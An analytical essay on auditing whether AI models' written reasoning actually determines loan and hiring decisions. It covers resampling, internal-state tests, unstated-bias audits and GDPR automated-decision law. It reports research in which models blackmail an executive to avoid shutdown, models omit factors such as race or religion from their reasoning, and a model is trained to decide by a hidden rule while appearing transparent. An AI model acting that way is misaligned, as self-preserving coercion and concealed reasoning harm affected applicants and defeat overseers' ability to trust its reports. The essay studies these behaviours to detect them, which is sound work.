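Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it has low necessity, meaning that changing it rarely changes the decision. But the model may have used a reasoning step even if editing that step leaves the decision unchanged. Other text may supply the same information, the model may work the step out again, or it may treat the edited text differently from its own.

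If the examiner deletes "The debt ratio is therefore 46%" from the loan reasoning, the last sentence still reports that the ratio exceeds the limit. In an overdetermined decision, the remaining text may also contain another complete ground for refusal. Basu and Chakraborty's data suggest that such redundancy affects necessity. In three models with generally low scores, necessity was 28% to 35% on reviews they wrote with conflicting points, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, and 3% to 18% on reviews with a single cue.

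The authors reply that redundant reasoning would still have to combine several observations, whereas in their tests almost any single sentence was enough to recover the answer. That reply is weak for a loan because the application stays in the model's input. A model that can calculate the ratio from it will decline the loan given any one sentence of the reasoning, or none. High sufficiency then has the same cause as low necessity, so it isn't separate evidence.

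A model may also write a deleted sentence again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore removed a sentence, had the model continue, and repeated the process until the idea no longer returned. They used a fictional scenario in which some models blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sentences that planned the blackmail were hard to eliminate, but eliminating them had a relatively large effect on the decision. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect. A simpler measure that let ideas return made all types of sentence look about equally important.

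The model may work out the right answer from the application instead of restoring a deleted or altered step. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model it tested could correct errors inserted into its reasoning, including models whose developers had not advertised that ability. In the loan test, a model might read the edited figure "42.5%", divide 1,840 by 4,000 and decline. It has ignored the edit in one sense, but its decision may have depended on the new calculation.

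This can reverse the ranking of explanations. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares deletion scores with people's judgements of whether the reasoning was faithful. When models had answered correctly, the scores tended to rank reasoning judged unfaithful above reasoning judged faithful (0.33, where 0.5 means no relationship). The paper's explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can replace a missing step, while a rationalisation built around a fixed answer may fail when a step is removed. People can't see what the model computed, so their judgements are an imperfect standard, but the paper found the same reversal when researchers had planted a hint and so knew more about what influenced the answer.

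### Edits the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues compared hand-written insertions with sentences the model produced itself. To get the model's own sentences, they had it continue from the same point many times and selected continuations that expressed the intended idea, such as doubt about a plan. Sentences that were hand-written or taken from another model or a different run had little effect on the final decision, but some of the model's own sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. In the blackmail scenario, 25% of the hand-written insertions had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11% of the model's own sentences.

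This method, called *resampling*, can replace hand edits in the loan test. The examiner stops the reasoning just before the ratio and has the model continue 400 times. Suppose it writes 46% in 388 runs and declines the loan in 380 of them. In the other 12, it misreads the payments as 1,480, gets a ratio of 37% and approves the loan in 11. Chance alone determines which figure the model writes, so the comparison is close to a randomised experiment. The model also writes each continuation itself, so the test doesn't rely on sentences it would never produce.

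However, resampling takes a lot of computation and only tests statements that the model makes in some runs but not others. If the model calculates 46% in all 400 runs, the examiner can't see how a different figure would have affected the decision and has to go back to editing the reasoning by hand.

Models may be fairly unlikely to recognise a hand edit as tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models were only slightly successful at detecting changes to their reasoning, and were about as good with other models' reasoning as with their own. But a model could give less weight to an unusual sentence without being able to report that someone had inserted it.

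Resampling can also show which sentences matter in an ordinary decision. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for a computing job. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified pushed the model strongly towards rejection. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. An examiner who looked only for sentences that accompany rejections would have mistaken this one for a cause.

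### When the decision changes

It is also easy to read too much into a decision that flips after an edit, because the model may simply follow whatever its reasoning contains. *RFEval* counts a model as faithful if it accepts a flawed argument and reaches the wrong answer, because the answer follows from the text. But a lender would not want a model to approve an applicant at 46% because it had accepted a flawed argument.

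The examiner can test whether the model is following instructions in the text by inserting a statement that should have no influence, such as "The application number is even, so the lender should approve." If that flips the decision as often as the false debt ratio does, the model is following instructions, and the result is little evidence that it relies on debt. Reversing the conclusion is the weakest edit because a model can copy the last sentence without using anything before it.

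Even reasoning that affects the decision may leave out what shaped it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied parts of it into a prompt that contained the question but not the hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer.

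Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. In lending, a postcode could similarly influence whether a model describes an irregular income as flexible or unstable. Editing the sentence about income might then flip the decision, so the sentence would pass the test. But the stated reason would not determine the outcome on its own, because the postcode, which the record omits, would have influenced how the model described the income.

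### Changing the fact and the sentence

An examiner can learn more by varying the payment figure separately in the application and the reasoning, which gives four combinations. The application lists payments of either 1,840 or 1,700. The examiner starts the reasoning with one of these figures and the matching ratio, and the model writes the rest. The table shows the number of refusals in 100 runs of each combination.

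| Application 46%, text 46% | Application 46%, text 42.5% | Application 42.5%, text 46% | Application 42.5%, text 42.5% | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 96 | 7 | 5 | The model takes the ratio from the application |
| 97 | 6 | 95 | 5 | The model takes the ratio from its reasoning |
| 97 | 95 | 94 | 5 | A high ratio in either place is enough for a refusal, or the contradiction is |
| 97 | 8 | 7 | 5 | The model declines only if both show a high ratio |
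| 97 | 60 | 45 | 5 | Both sources have some influence |
| 97 | 96 | 96 | 95 | Neither figure matters, or another ground is enough for a refusal |

In the first row, the lender's letter can correctly give debt as the reason, even though the model did not use the ratio it wrote down. In the second row, the decision depends on the recorded reasoning. This makes the reasoning better evidence of how the model decided, but an error in it could lead to an applicant being denied the loan.

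The third row shows why the examiner needs all four combinations. Changing the sentence reduces refusals by 89 (from 94 to 5) with the 42.5% application, but by only 2 (from 97 to 95) with the original application, where refusals stay high with either sentence. An examiner who tested only the original application would wrongly conclude that the model ignores its reasoning.

To test whether the contradiction itself causes the refusals, the examiner can combine a 42.5% application with text that gives the ratio as 40%. The figures disagree but are both within the limit, so if the model approves, disagreement alone did not cause the refusals. The examiner should also read the new text in the mismatched runs, because a refusal that follows "Correction: the ratio is 46%" means something different from one that simply repeats 42.5%.

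To run these combinations, an examiner must be able to edit the model's reasoning. Han and colleagues explain that closed models often block such edits by checking a digital signature on the reasoning. When they put the altered reasoning in an ordinary message, models often treated it as something the user had said. An examiner who can only send messages to the lender's model is therefore testing how it responds to an outside argument.

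### Looking inside the model

An examiner with access to a model's internal states can test whether the decision depends on the reasoning by changing those states instead of the text. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) run a model with and without reasoning in the prompt. In the run with reasoning, they then replace the internal states at the positions of the reasoning text with states from the other run. If the model was using the text, the answer should become less likely.

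Replacing internal states can disrupt a model wherever it is done, so the researchers repeat the process at the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. If R is the fall in the answer's log-probability for the reasoning positions and C is the fall for the random ones, their index is:

CoT Mediation Index = max(0, R − C) / (R + C)

If R is 0.9 and C is 0.1, the index is 0.8, which suggests that the answer depended on the reasoning. If both are 0.5, the index is zero, because the reasoning positions mattered no more than any others. The researchers also set the index to zero if both falls are tiny.

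They calculated the index for each layer, or processing stage, of eleven small models. The average was highest for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, at 0.12, and was zero for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model trained to reason, scored 0.08, while the much larger phi-4 scored below 0.01.

The experiment can't support broad conclusions about these models. It used only 10 to 20 questions from each dataset, and the prompt usually supplied the reasoning, so the models were reading text they hadn't written. For one dataset, the prompt contained no reasoning, only "Let's think step by step" followed by the answer, yet the researchers report that models almost entirely bypassed their reasoning there. They do warn that a low index doesn't prove a bypass, because a model can read the text in an early layer and store the information at other positions.

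Another internal test, from *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), finds concepts that are active both in a model's reasoning and in its prediction of the answer, removes them from the model's internal state and measures how far the answer's probability falls. If removing a concept such as "too much debt" made the loan's refusal much less likely, that would be evidence that the concept supported the refusal. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes a method that blocks the model's attention, the mechanism by which one part of a text influences another. In principle, an examiner could use this to stop the model from using the reasoning while still letting it read the application.

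Internal measures need testing too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares its measures on two models that differ in how often they openly mention what influenced them. Its blocking measure, which tests whether the reasoning was necessary, ranked the two models in the wrong order, while measures based on small changes to the internal state ranked them correctly. Before reporting an internal score, an examiner should show that it gives the right result on one model built to ignore its reasoning and another built to rely on it.

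### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Recorded reasoning deserves more trust when the task is hard, according to an argument that Macar and colleagues attribute to Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A model produces each word or piece of a word in one pass through its network, and it can do only a limited amount of computation in that pass. For anything longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The written steps are then part of the computation, so removing them should affect the answer.

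The evidence for this is reasonable. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, models relied more on their reasoning when sums were longer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that mathematics problems with more steps tended to have a higher index, although they tested only 20 problems on one old model.

The argument applies only to work that the model can't do without writing, and models can do more without writing as they improve. The declined loan involves one division and two comparisons, which a current model can probably do without writing out the steps. The argument would be much stronger if the model had to classify 300 bank transactions and add up the debts. Even then, it would apply only to the sums, not to everything else that influenced the decision. A model might need to write down each payment but never mention that a foreign name had made it count a family transfer as debt.

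The examiner can check whether the argument applies by asking the model for decisions without any reasoning. Suppose the model gets 196 of 200 test applications right when it reasons in writing and 195 right when it answers immediately. It doesn't need the written reasoning for applications like these, so the argument gives no grounds for trusting that reasoning. If the model gets only 120 right when it answers immediately, it does need to write something, and the examiner can use the edits to find out which sentences it needs.

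## Can a factor missing from the record change the decision?

The tests so far start from a cited fact or a sentence of reasoning in the record. But a reason binds only if nothing left unstated would change the outcome, and that condition needs a different test. An *unstated factor* is one that changes decisions but doesn't appear in the record as a reason. If a language model declines more applications from one postcode but cites only the debt ratio, the postcode is an unstated factor.

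Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turn this idea into two conditions that an examiner can check. The examiner takes a large set of applications and writes two versions of each, one with the factor present and one with it absent or reversed. The factor is unstated if:

1. it shifts decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and
2. the recorded reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision flips.

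The second condition covers only flipped pairs because pairs with the same decision are no evidence that the factor influenced the decision. The paper calls a factor that meets the conditions an "unverbalized bias", using "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. For example, a lender may have good reasons to prefer secured loans. If its records never mention collateral, they are incomplete, but the lender hasn't necessarily discriminated against anyone.

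### From planted cues to hiring decisions

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, which changed the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly reported that models used hints without acknowledging them.

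Researchers know what to look for when they plant a cue, but loan files don't usually contain hints about the right answer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked for the same pattern in job applications. They gave models real résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and told the models not to discriminate. The instructions worked when the prompt was simple. But when the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

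The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a setting where interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. The decision flipped for 63 résumés, but the reasoning never acknowledged race or gender as a factor, so reading those files alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Searching for factors

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice so that an examiner could also find factors nobody had suspected. Their program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. It gives these 30 applications, but not the tested model's decisions, to OpenAI's o3, which lists attributes that might sway a biased person. o3 listed 256 attributes for loans. The program then removed duplicates and attributes it could not vary cleanly, which left 152.

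A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes the two versions of each application. GPT-5.2 then rates a sample of each factor's pairs on how well they isolate that factor. The program drops the factor unless at least 75% of the sampled pairs get one of the top two ratings out of five. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, this check removed 42% of the factors. Résumé length failed because the shorter résumés had also lost achievements. School prestige failed because the pairs often changed the degree as well as the university.

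Next, the program collects the tested model's decisions on unaltered applications and drops any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of them. Dropping these factors saves money, since the test is for factors the model leaves unstated. This step removed 53 to 86 of the 152 loan factors, depending on the model.

The remaining factors go through the paired test in batches, starting with 200 applications. After each batch, GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs, and the program drops the factor if more than 30% of those pairs cite it. The program then tests whether the flips go mostly in one direction.

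### McNemar's test

Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the factor, and c the number in which it approves only the version without it. If n is the total number of pairs:

Net effect = (b − c) / n

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose an examiner tests 2,500 pairs of loan applications that are identical except that one in each pair includes a sentence about the applicant's religion. In 220 pairs, the model approves only the application with the sentence, and in 130 it approves only the one without it. Including the sentence therefore raises the approval rate by 3.6 percentage points (90 out of 2,500).

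If the sentence made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. Out of 350 flips, the examiner would expect 175 in each direction, with a standard deviation of about 9.4. A result of 220 in one direction is 4.8 standard deviations above that, and squaring that number gives McNemar's statistic, (220 − 130)² / 350 = 23.1. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance only about 5% of the time.

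A tenth of the data, 250 pairs, would have 22 flips one way and 13 the other if the proportions stayed the same. The net effect would still be 3.6 points, but the statistic would be only 9² / 35 = 2.3, too small to rule out chance. An examiner who tested only 250 applications could therefore report "no significant effect" for the same system.

The 3.84 threshold suits a single factor chosen in advance. If an examiner tests 80 factors that have no effect, about four will exceed it by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of factors. With 80 factors, the rate falls from 5% to 0.0625%, and the statistic must exceed about 11.7, which the invented result of 23.1 still does.

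Checking the results after every batch creates a similar problem, because each check is another chance of a lucky result. The program sets a higher threshold early on to compensate. If t is the fraction of the applications tested so far, the statistic must exceed 11.7 / t, which is 46.8 after a quarter of the pairs and 23.4 after half. The program also abandons a factor if, after at least 25 flips, its estimated chance of reaching significance is below 1%. Together, these rules reduce the amount of testing by about a third.

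### Results for seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, all released in 2025, on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The next table gives the largest unstated effect of each kind in percentage points. Every effect favours women or applicants from a minority group.

| Model | Women: hiring | Women: loans | Women: admissions | Minority: hiring | Minority: loans | Minority: admissions |
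|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 2.1 | – | 3.3 | – | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | – | – | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 | – | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.1 | – | 3.1 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 2.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | – | – | 3.7 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Of all the factors without a reported effect, the program excluded 83% because the model cited them too often, and only the other 17% failed to reach significance, so a dash doesn't mean that the model treated both groups alike.

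Some of the effects came from language rather than directly from race or gender. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more loans when applications were in correct English (2.1 to 4.8 points), and both Gemma models approved more when the tone was formal (3.3 and 4.4 points). QwQ-32B invited more job candidates to interview if their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish (4.0 points), although the job didn't require it. A lender that audited only for race and gender would have missed the effects of correct English and formal tone.

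Two loan applications in the test differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across the whole test, applicants with a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, but in pairs where the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. Automated editing may have influenced the result in this pair, because it gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia, and that unusual combination could itself have affected the decision.

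The paper reports 52 unstated effects, but only 35 of them (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though every effect was supposed to have passed a much stricter test. A likely reason is that the researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for comparing two separate groups and ignores that both versions of an application describe the same person.

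Suppose the decision flips one way in 80 of 2,500 pairs and the other way in 40, and the model approves about half of all applications. McNemar's statistic is 13.3, which exceeds even the corrected threshold of 11.7. The net effect is 1.6 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.5 if the calculation uses the pairing and −1.2 to 4.4 if it doesn't. So the 17 effects whose intervals include zero may still be real, but their sizes are very uncertain. An examiner should report paired intervals.

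The researchers describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict thresholds suppress borderline results. That is a good reason to think they missed some factors, but not to think they underestimated the effects they reported. A small effect is more likely to pass a strict threshold when chance has exaggerated it, so some of the reported effects are probably too large.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the program on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, secretly in 40 configurations and openly in another 40. The program detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini mistook related words in the financial reasoning for an admission of the bias.

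### Flips that cancel out

McNemar's test measures net direction, so it can miss a factor that helps some applicants and harms others. Suppose the lender's branches give the model different instructions, and self-employment helps applicants at one branch and hurts them at another. The examiner tests 500 pairs from each. The model approves only the self-employed version in 150 pairs from the first branch, and only the other version in 150 pairs from the second. Across both branches, the statistic is (150 − 150)² / 300, which is zero.

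Yet the decision flipped in 300 of 1,000 pairs, or 30%. If it flips only 4% of the time when the examiner reruns identical applications, chance accounts for about 40 of those flips. Self-employment therefore affects the decision, but an examiner who relied on McNemar's test would have reported no effect.

The examiner should therefore also calculate the total flip rate, (b + c) / n, and compare it with the rerun baseline. If the total is high but the net effect is close to zero, the examiner should divide the applications into groups. Within each branch, all 150 flips go in one direction, and the statistic is 150. An examiner who doesn't know that the branches differ can look for what applications that flipped in the same direction have in common, then test that idea on new pairs.

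The pairs need to be written more carefully to measure the total than to measure the net effect. Random flips go both ways equally often, so they tend to cancel out in McNemar's test, but they all count towards the total. Flips caused by clumsy rewording also count towards it, and the harmless edit described earlier would reveal them.

In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments, the decision typically flipped in 5% to 20% of pairs, but the net effects they detected ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, so most flips cancelled out. Some of these flips surely came from randomness in the models' answers, and some may have been real effects in opposite directions. The researchers ran each version only once, so their data can't separate the two.

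An effect can also depend on which outcome the examiner measures. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, with identical résumés. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men, but most recommended lower pay for women. An audit of hiring alone would have suggested that being female was an advantage. A lender should likewise test interest rates and loan sizes as well as approvals.

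### Proxies

A *proxy* is a fact that carries information about another fact. For example, a lender can remove an applicant's race from the file but leave in a postcode, first name or university from which the model can infer it.

Karvonen and Marks tested this by removing names from résumés and adding a line about membership of a college alumni network. The line named either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or one with mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black institutions. Something other than race, such as the colleges' reputations, could explain the difference, although the researchers chose institutions of similar standing in the same cities.

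Their best evidence that race was involved came from the internal states of four open-weight models. They used a separate set of invented cases, with no résumés, to find the pattern in each model that tracks race. When they moved that pattern to a neutral midpoint, the effect of the colleges shrank sharply. An examiner without access to the internal state can't run this test.

An alternative that takes less work is to compare the suspected proxy with similar facts that carry different associations. After finding the Spanish effect in hiring, Arcuschin and colleagues wrote versions of the résumés with fluent French, German and Mandarin. If the models were rewarding language skills in general, all four languages should have helped.

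| Effect on interviews, in points | Spanish | Mandarin | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The pattern suggests that Spanish worked partly as a sign of ethnicity. But this interpretation is tentative, because each figure comes from only 200 pairs and none of the effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

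Removing an obvious signal, such as a name, may be enough to prevent bias in some cases. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format under male and female names. The résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under female names. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the names eliminated almost the whole effect. Those résumés may have contained few other signs of gender. The paper cites other research in which hobbies and languages affected decisions even without a name.

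Removing a name can also introduce a new change. When the researchers replaced names with a placeholder, it triggered GPT-4o's safety filter, and the model refused 42% of the requests. If the examiner had counted those refusals as rejections, the placeholder would have seemed to affect the decisions strongly.

Proxies also complicate the check for mentions. Suppose the stated reason for a refusal is "Length of residence", but the model gives short residence more weight when the applicant has a foreign name. The record includes a fact that affected the decision but omits the applicant's name, which determined how much that fact counted. To detect this, the examiner varies both facts and tests whether short residence counts against applicants with foreign names more than it does against others.

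### What counts as a mention

Arcuschin and colleagues' definition counts a factor as cited even if the reasoning mentions it only to dismiss it. This matters most for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose reasoning often mentions applicants' backgrounds. In one admissions case, it described an applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and counted this in her favour. In loan cases, it sometimes mentioned the applicant's background but called it irrelevant to the financial assessment. For Grok, the program reported only three of the 30 factors that were unstated in at least one other model.

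The paper calls Grok the most transparent model, which is fair for the admissions example. But if the reasoning includes a claim that religion was irrelevant, and changing the applicant's religion changes the decision, the record contains a false assurance, which is worse than leaving religion out. The program would still exclude religion from its results if such claims were common.

An examiner can avoid this by sorting mentions of the factor into three groups: grounds for the decision, repetitions of the applicant's details, and denials that the factor had any influence. Only the first group should count as citing the factor. If the paired test finds an influence despite a denial, the examiner should report the contradiction separately.

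Excluding factors before testing them is also risky. Grok mentioned applicants' minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions decisions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and the paper states that the same bias operates in both. But the program had dropped the factor for Grok before testing it, so nobody measured its effect, and Grok may have mentioned minority status without it changing any decisions.

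The 30% threshold is arbitrary, as the researchers more or less acknowledge. They chose it to allow for errors by GPT-5-mini, which agreed with human judgements in 84 of 100 samples. When the two disagreed, it was more often because GPT-5-mini flagged a mention that the humans didn't. For the factors they tested, the exact threshold made little difference, because models usually cited a factor either very often or hardly ever. In unaltered applications, lowering the threshold to 20% would have excluded 6% more factors, and raising it to 40% would have kept 5% more.

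A threshold is harder to defend when each applicant is entitled to accurate reasons. Suppose the model cites religion in 40% of 350 flipped pairs. Religion then no longer counts as an unstated factor under the definition, even though the model does not mention it in 210 of those pairs. An examiner checking refusal letters should report how many omit the factor, not only whether the citation rate is above or below the threshold.

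### Is incomplete reasoning still useful?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that people have drawn too strong a conclusion from experiments like these. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR accepts that recorded reasoning can leave things out, but asks whether it still contains enough to show what a model is doing.

Anthropic gave its models a question along with a clue, such as a professor's opinion or a piece of code that revealed the answer, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the clue. METR points out that a model can take in a clue this simple without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the reasoning to mention it. A complicated clue should be more likely to appear, because the model needs the written reasoning to work it out.

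To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue. A second model, which was given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs in which a clue had been used. It wrongly flagged about 4% of solutions reached without a clue.

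This is good evidence that omissions don't make recorded reasoning worthless, and it supports the argument that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. It is less reassuring about loans. A name or a religion resembles METR's simplest clues, because a model can recognise it at once. METR's detector could still spot the use of simple clues, but probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a valid solution. A refusal based on a 46% debt ratio does not look suspicious, even if the model would have approved someone else with the same ratio. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and it acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

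Examiners can learn more from a model's reasoning about a loan by comparing its responses to both versions of an application. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs, a janitor reported an income of 156,564 dollars. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Neither response looks strange alone, but comparing them reveals the inconsistency, which the lender could address by, for example, requiring proof of income from everyone.

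A model's written reasoning may contain no clue to the factor that decided the outcome. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide loans by an unstated rule while its written reasons looked complete.

### Factors nobody proposed

Arcuschin and colleagues' program draws its list of factors from only 30 applications, so it can easily miss something that appears in one file in a hundred. It also looks for attributes that might influence a biased person, but a language model might respond to things no loan officer would notice, such as the order of the documents or the format of a bank statement.

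Repeating the search can reveal effects that a single run misses. When the researchers ran it five times on loan decisions with Gemma 3 12B, they found an effect of gender in all five runs, of English proficiency in four, and of minority ethnicity in only two. Each effect had the same direction in every run where it appeared. An examiner who ran the search once and found no effect of ethnicity would have had little reason to rule one out.

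The examiner can also find candidates in the lender's own records. In the like-cases test described earlier, applicants without a guarantor got far more approvals in the northern district than elsewhere. The examiner can change only the district in those files and see whether the decisions flip. If they don't, something else in the files explains the difference. Staff and rejected applicants may also have suspicions worth testing.

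A factor that affects decisions in one task may not affect them in another, or the model may cite it there. English proficiency was an unstated factor in loan decisions. In hiring, it shifted decisions by 21.5 points in one test, but the models cited it. Writing style had no significant effect in hiring. A lender therefore can't rely on a list of factors from an audit of another company's recruitment system, even if both companies use the same model.

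### One applicant's case

A group effect doesn't show whether an unstated factor changed the outcome for a particular person. In the invented test of religion, the decision stayed the same in 2,150 of the 2,500 pairs. It changed in the other 350, but some of those changes were due to chance, and 130 went against the overall direction. The declined applicant with the 46% ratio therefore can't infer from the average effect of 3.6 points that religion affected the refusal.

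The examiner has to run that person's application many times, both in its original form and with a different religion. If the model declines the original in 96 of 100 runs and the changed version in 95, there is no sign that religion mattered for this applicant, even though it matters for others.

Another applicant, closer to the lender's limit, might be declined in 70 of 100 runs with the actual religion and 40 of 100 with a different one. Religion clearly affects the decision, but the model declines the application fairly often either way, so this refusal might have happened anyway. If the applicant's religion never makes approval more likely, it accounts for 30 of the 70 refusals, or 43%. A court expert could tell the applicant that religion raised the risk of refusal from 40% to 70%, but not that it probably caused this refusal.

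The group test can also miss a factor that matters in only a few cases. Suppose a factor leads to refusal in five unusual applications and has no effect on the other 2,495. The test statistic would be 5, which is too small to be significant after correcting for 80 factors. An examiner might reasonably drop the factor from the audit, even though it could be the whole reason those five applicants were refused.

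## When a person signs an AI recommendation

At some lenders, a system recommends a decision and a loan officer makes it. The officer sees "Decline: excessive obligations in relation to income", adds a sentence about the applicant's debts and signs. The examiner then also has to determine whether the officer refused the loan for the stated reasons or followed the recommendation and added the reasons afterward.

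Let H(x, r) be the officer's decision, where x is the file and r is the recommendation. If the signed reasons cite only facts in the file, the recommendation is a possible unstated factor, and the examiner can test for its influence by keeping x fixed and changing r. Read strictly, exclusivity requires H(x, decline) to equal H(x, approve). Few lenders would want that in every case, because recommendations that never changed a decision would be useless. An officer may rely on the system, but should then record that reliance as a reason.

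### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder to argue that a human signature puts a decision outside this rule. The judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

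A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

The Court held that a "decision" can include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender would generally not have the information to explain the score. An agency may produce such a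 score only under one of Article 22's exceptions, and the applicant has a right to an explanation, which the Court later interpreted in C-203/22.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. Refusal rates alone are weak evidence for such a finding. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. Its officers may have followed the scores, or they may have seen the same debts in the files and would have refused 95 of those applicants without the scores.

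Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), applied it to a system for estimating jobseekers' prospects. Counsellors at the public employment service formally made the final decision, but the court held that profiling counts as an automated decision if it decisively guides the person who acts on it. This case is closer to the invented loan example than SCHUFA is, because in both the person deciding and the system belong to the same organisation.

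The same court set a limit in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit score, and a lower court considered it enough that such scores are decisive in how companies treat customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling because the lower court had identified no specific decision about this customer. An examiner relying on SCHUFA in Austria therefore has to connect the score to a particular decision.

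Regulators have mostly applied the judgment to decisions that nobody signed. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, datenschutz notizen's summary of recent enforcement, describes a case in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process, found no human involvement and ruled in September 2025 that the credit agency KSV1870 had made an automated decision. It barred the agency from scoring that customer for such decisions without consent.

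PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* advises lenders that want to stay outside Article 22 to record how much weight the score had compared with other criteria, and to show that it played only a supporting role. But an officer can write that the score was one factor among many without having considered any others, so the examiner has to test how officers actually decide.

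### How far recommendations move people

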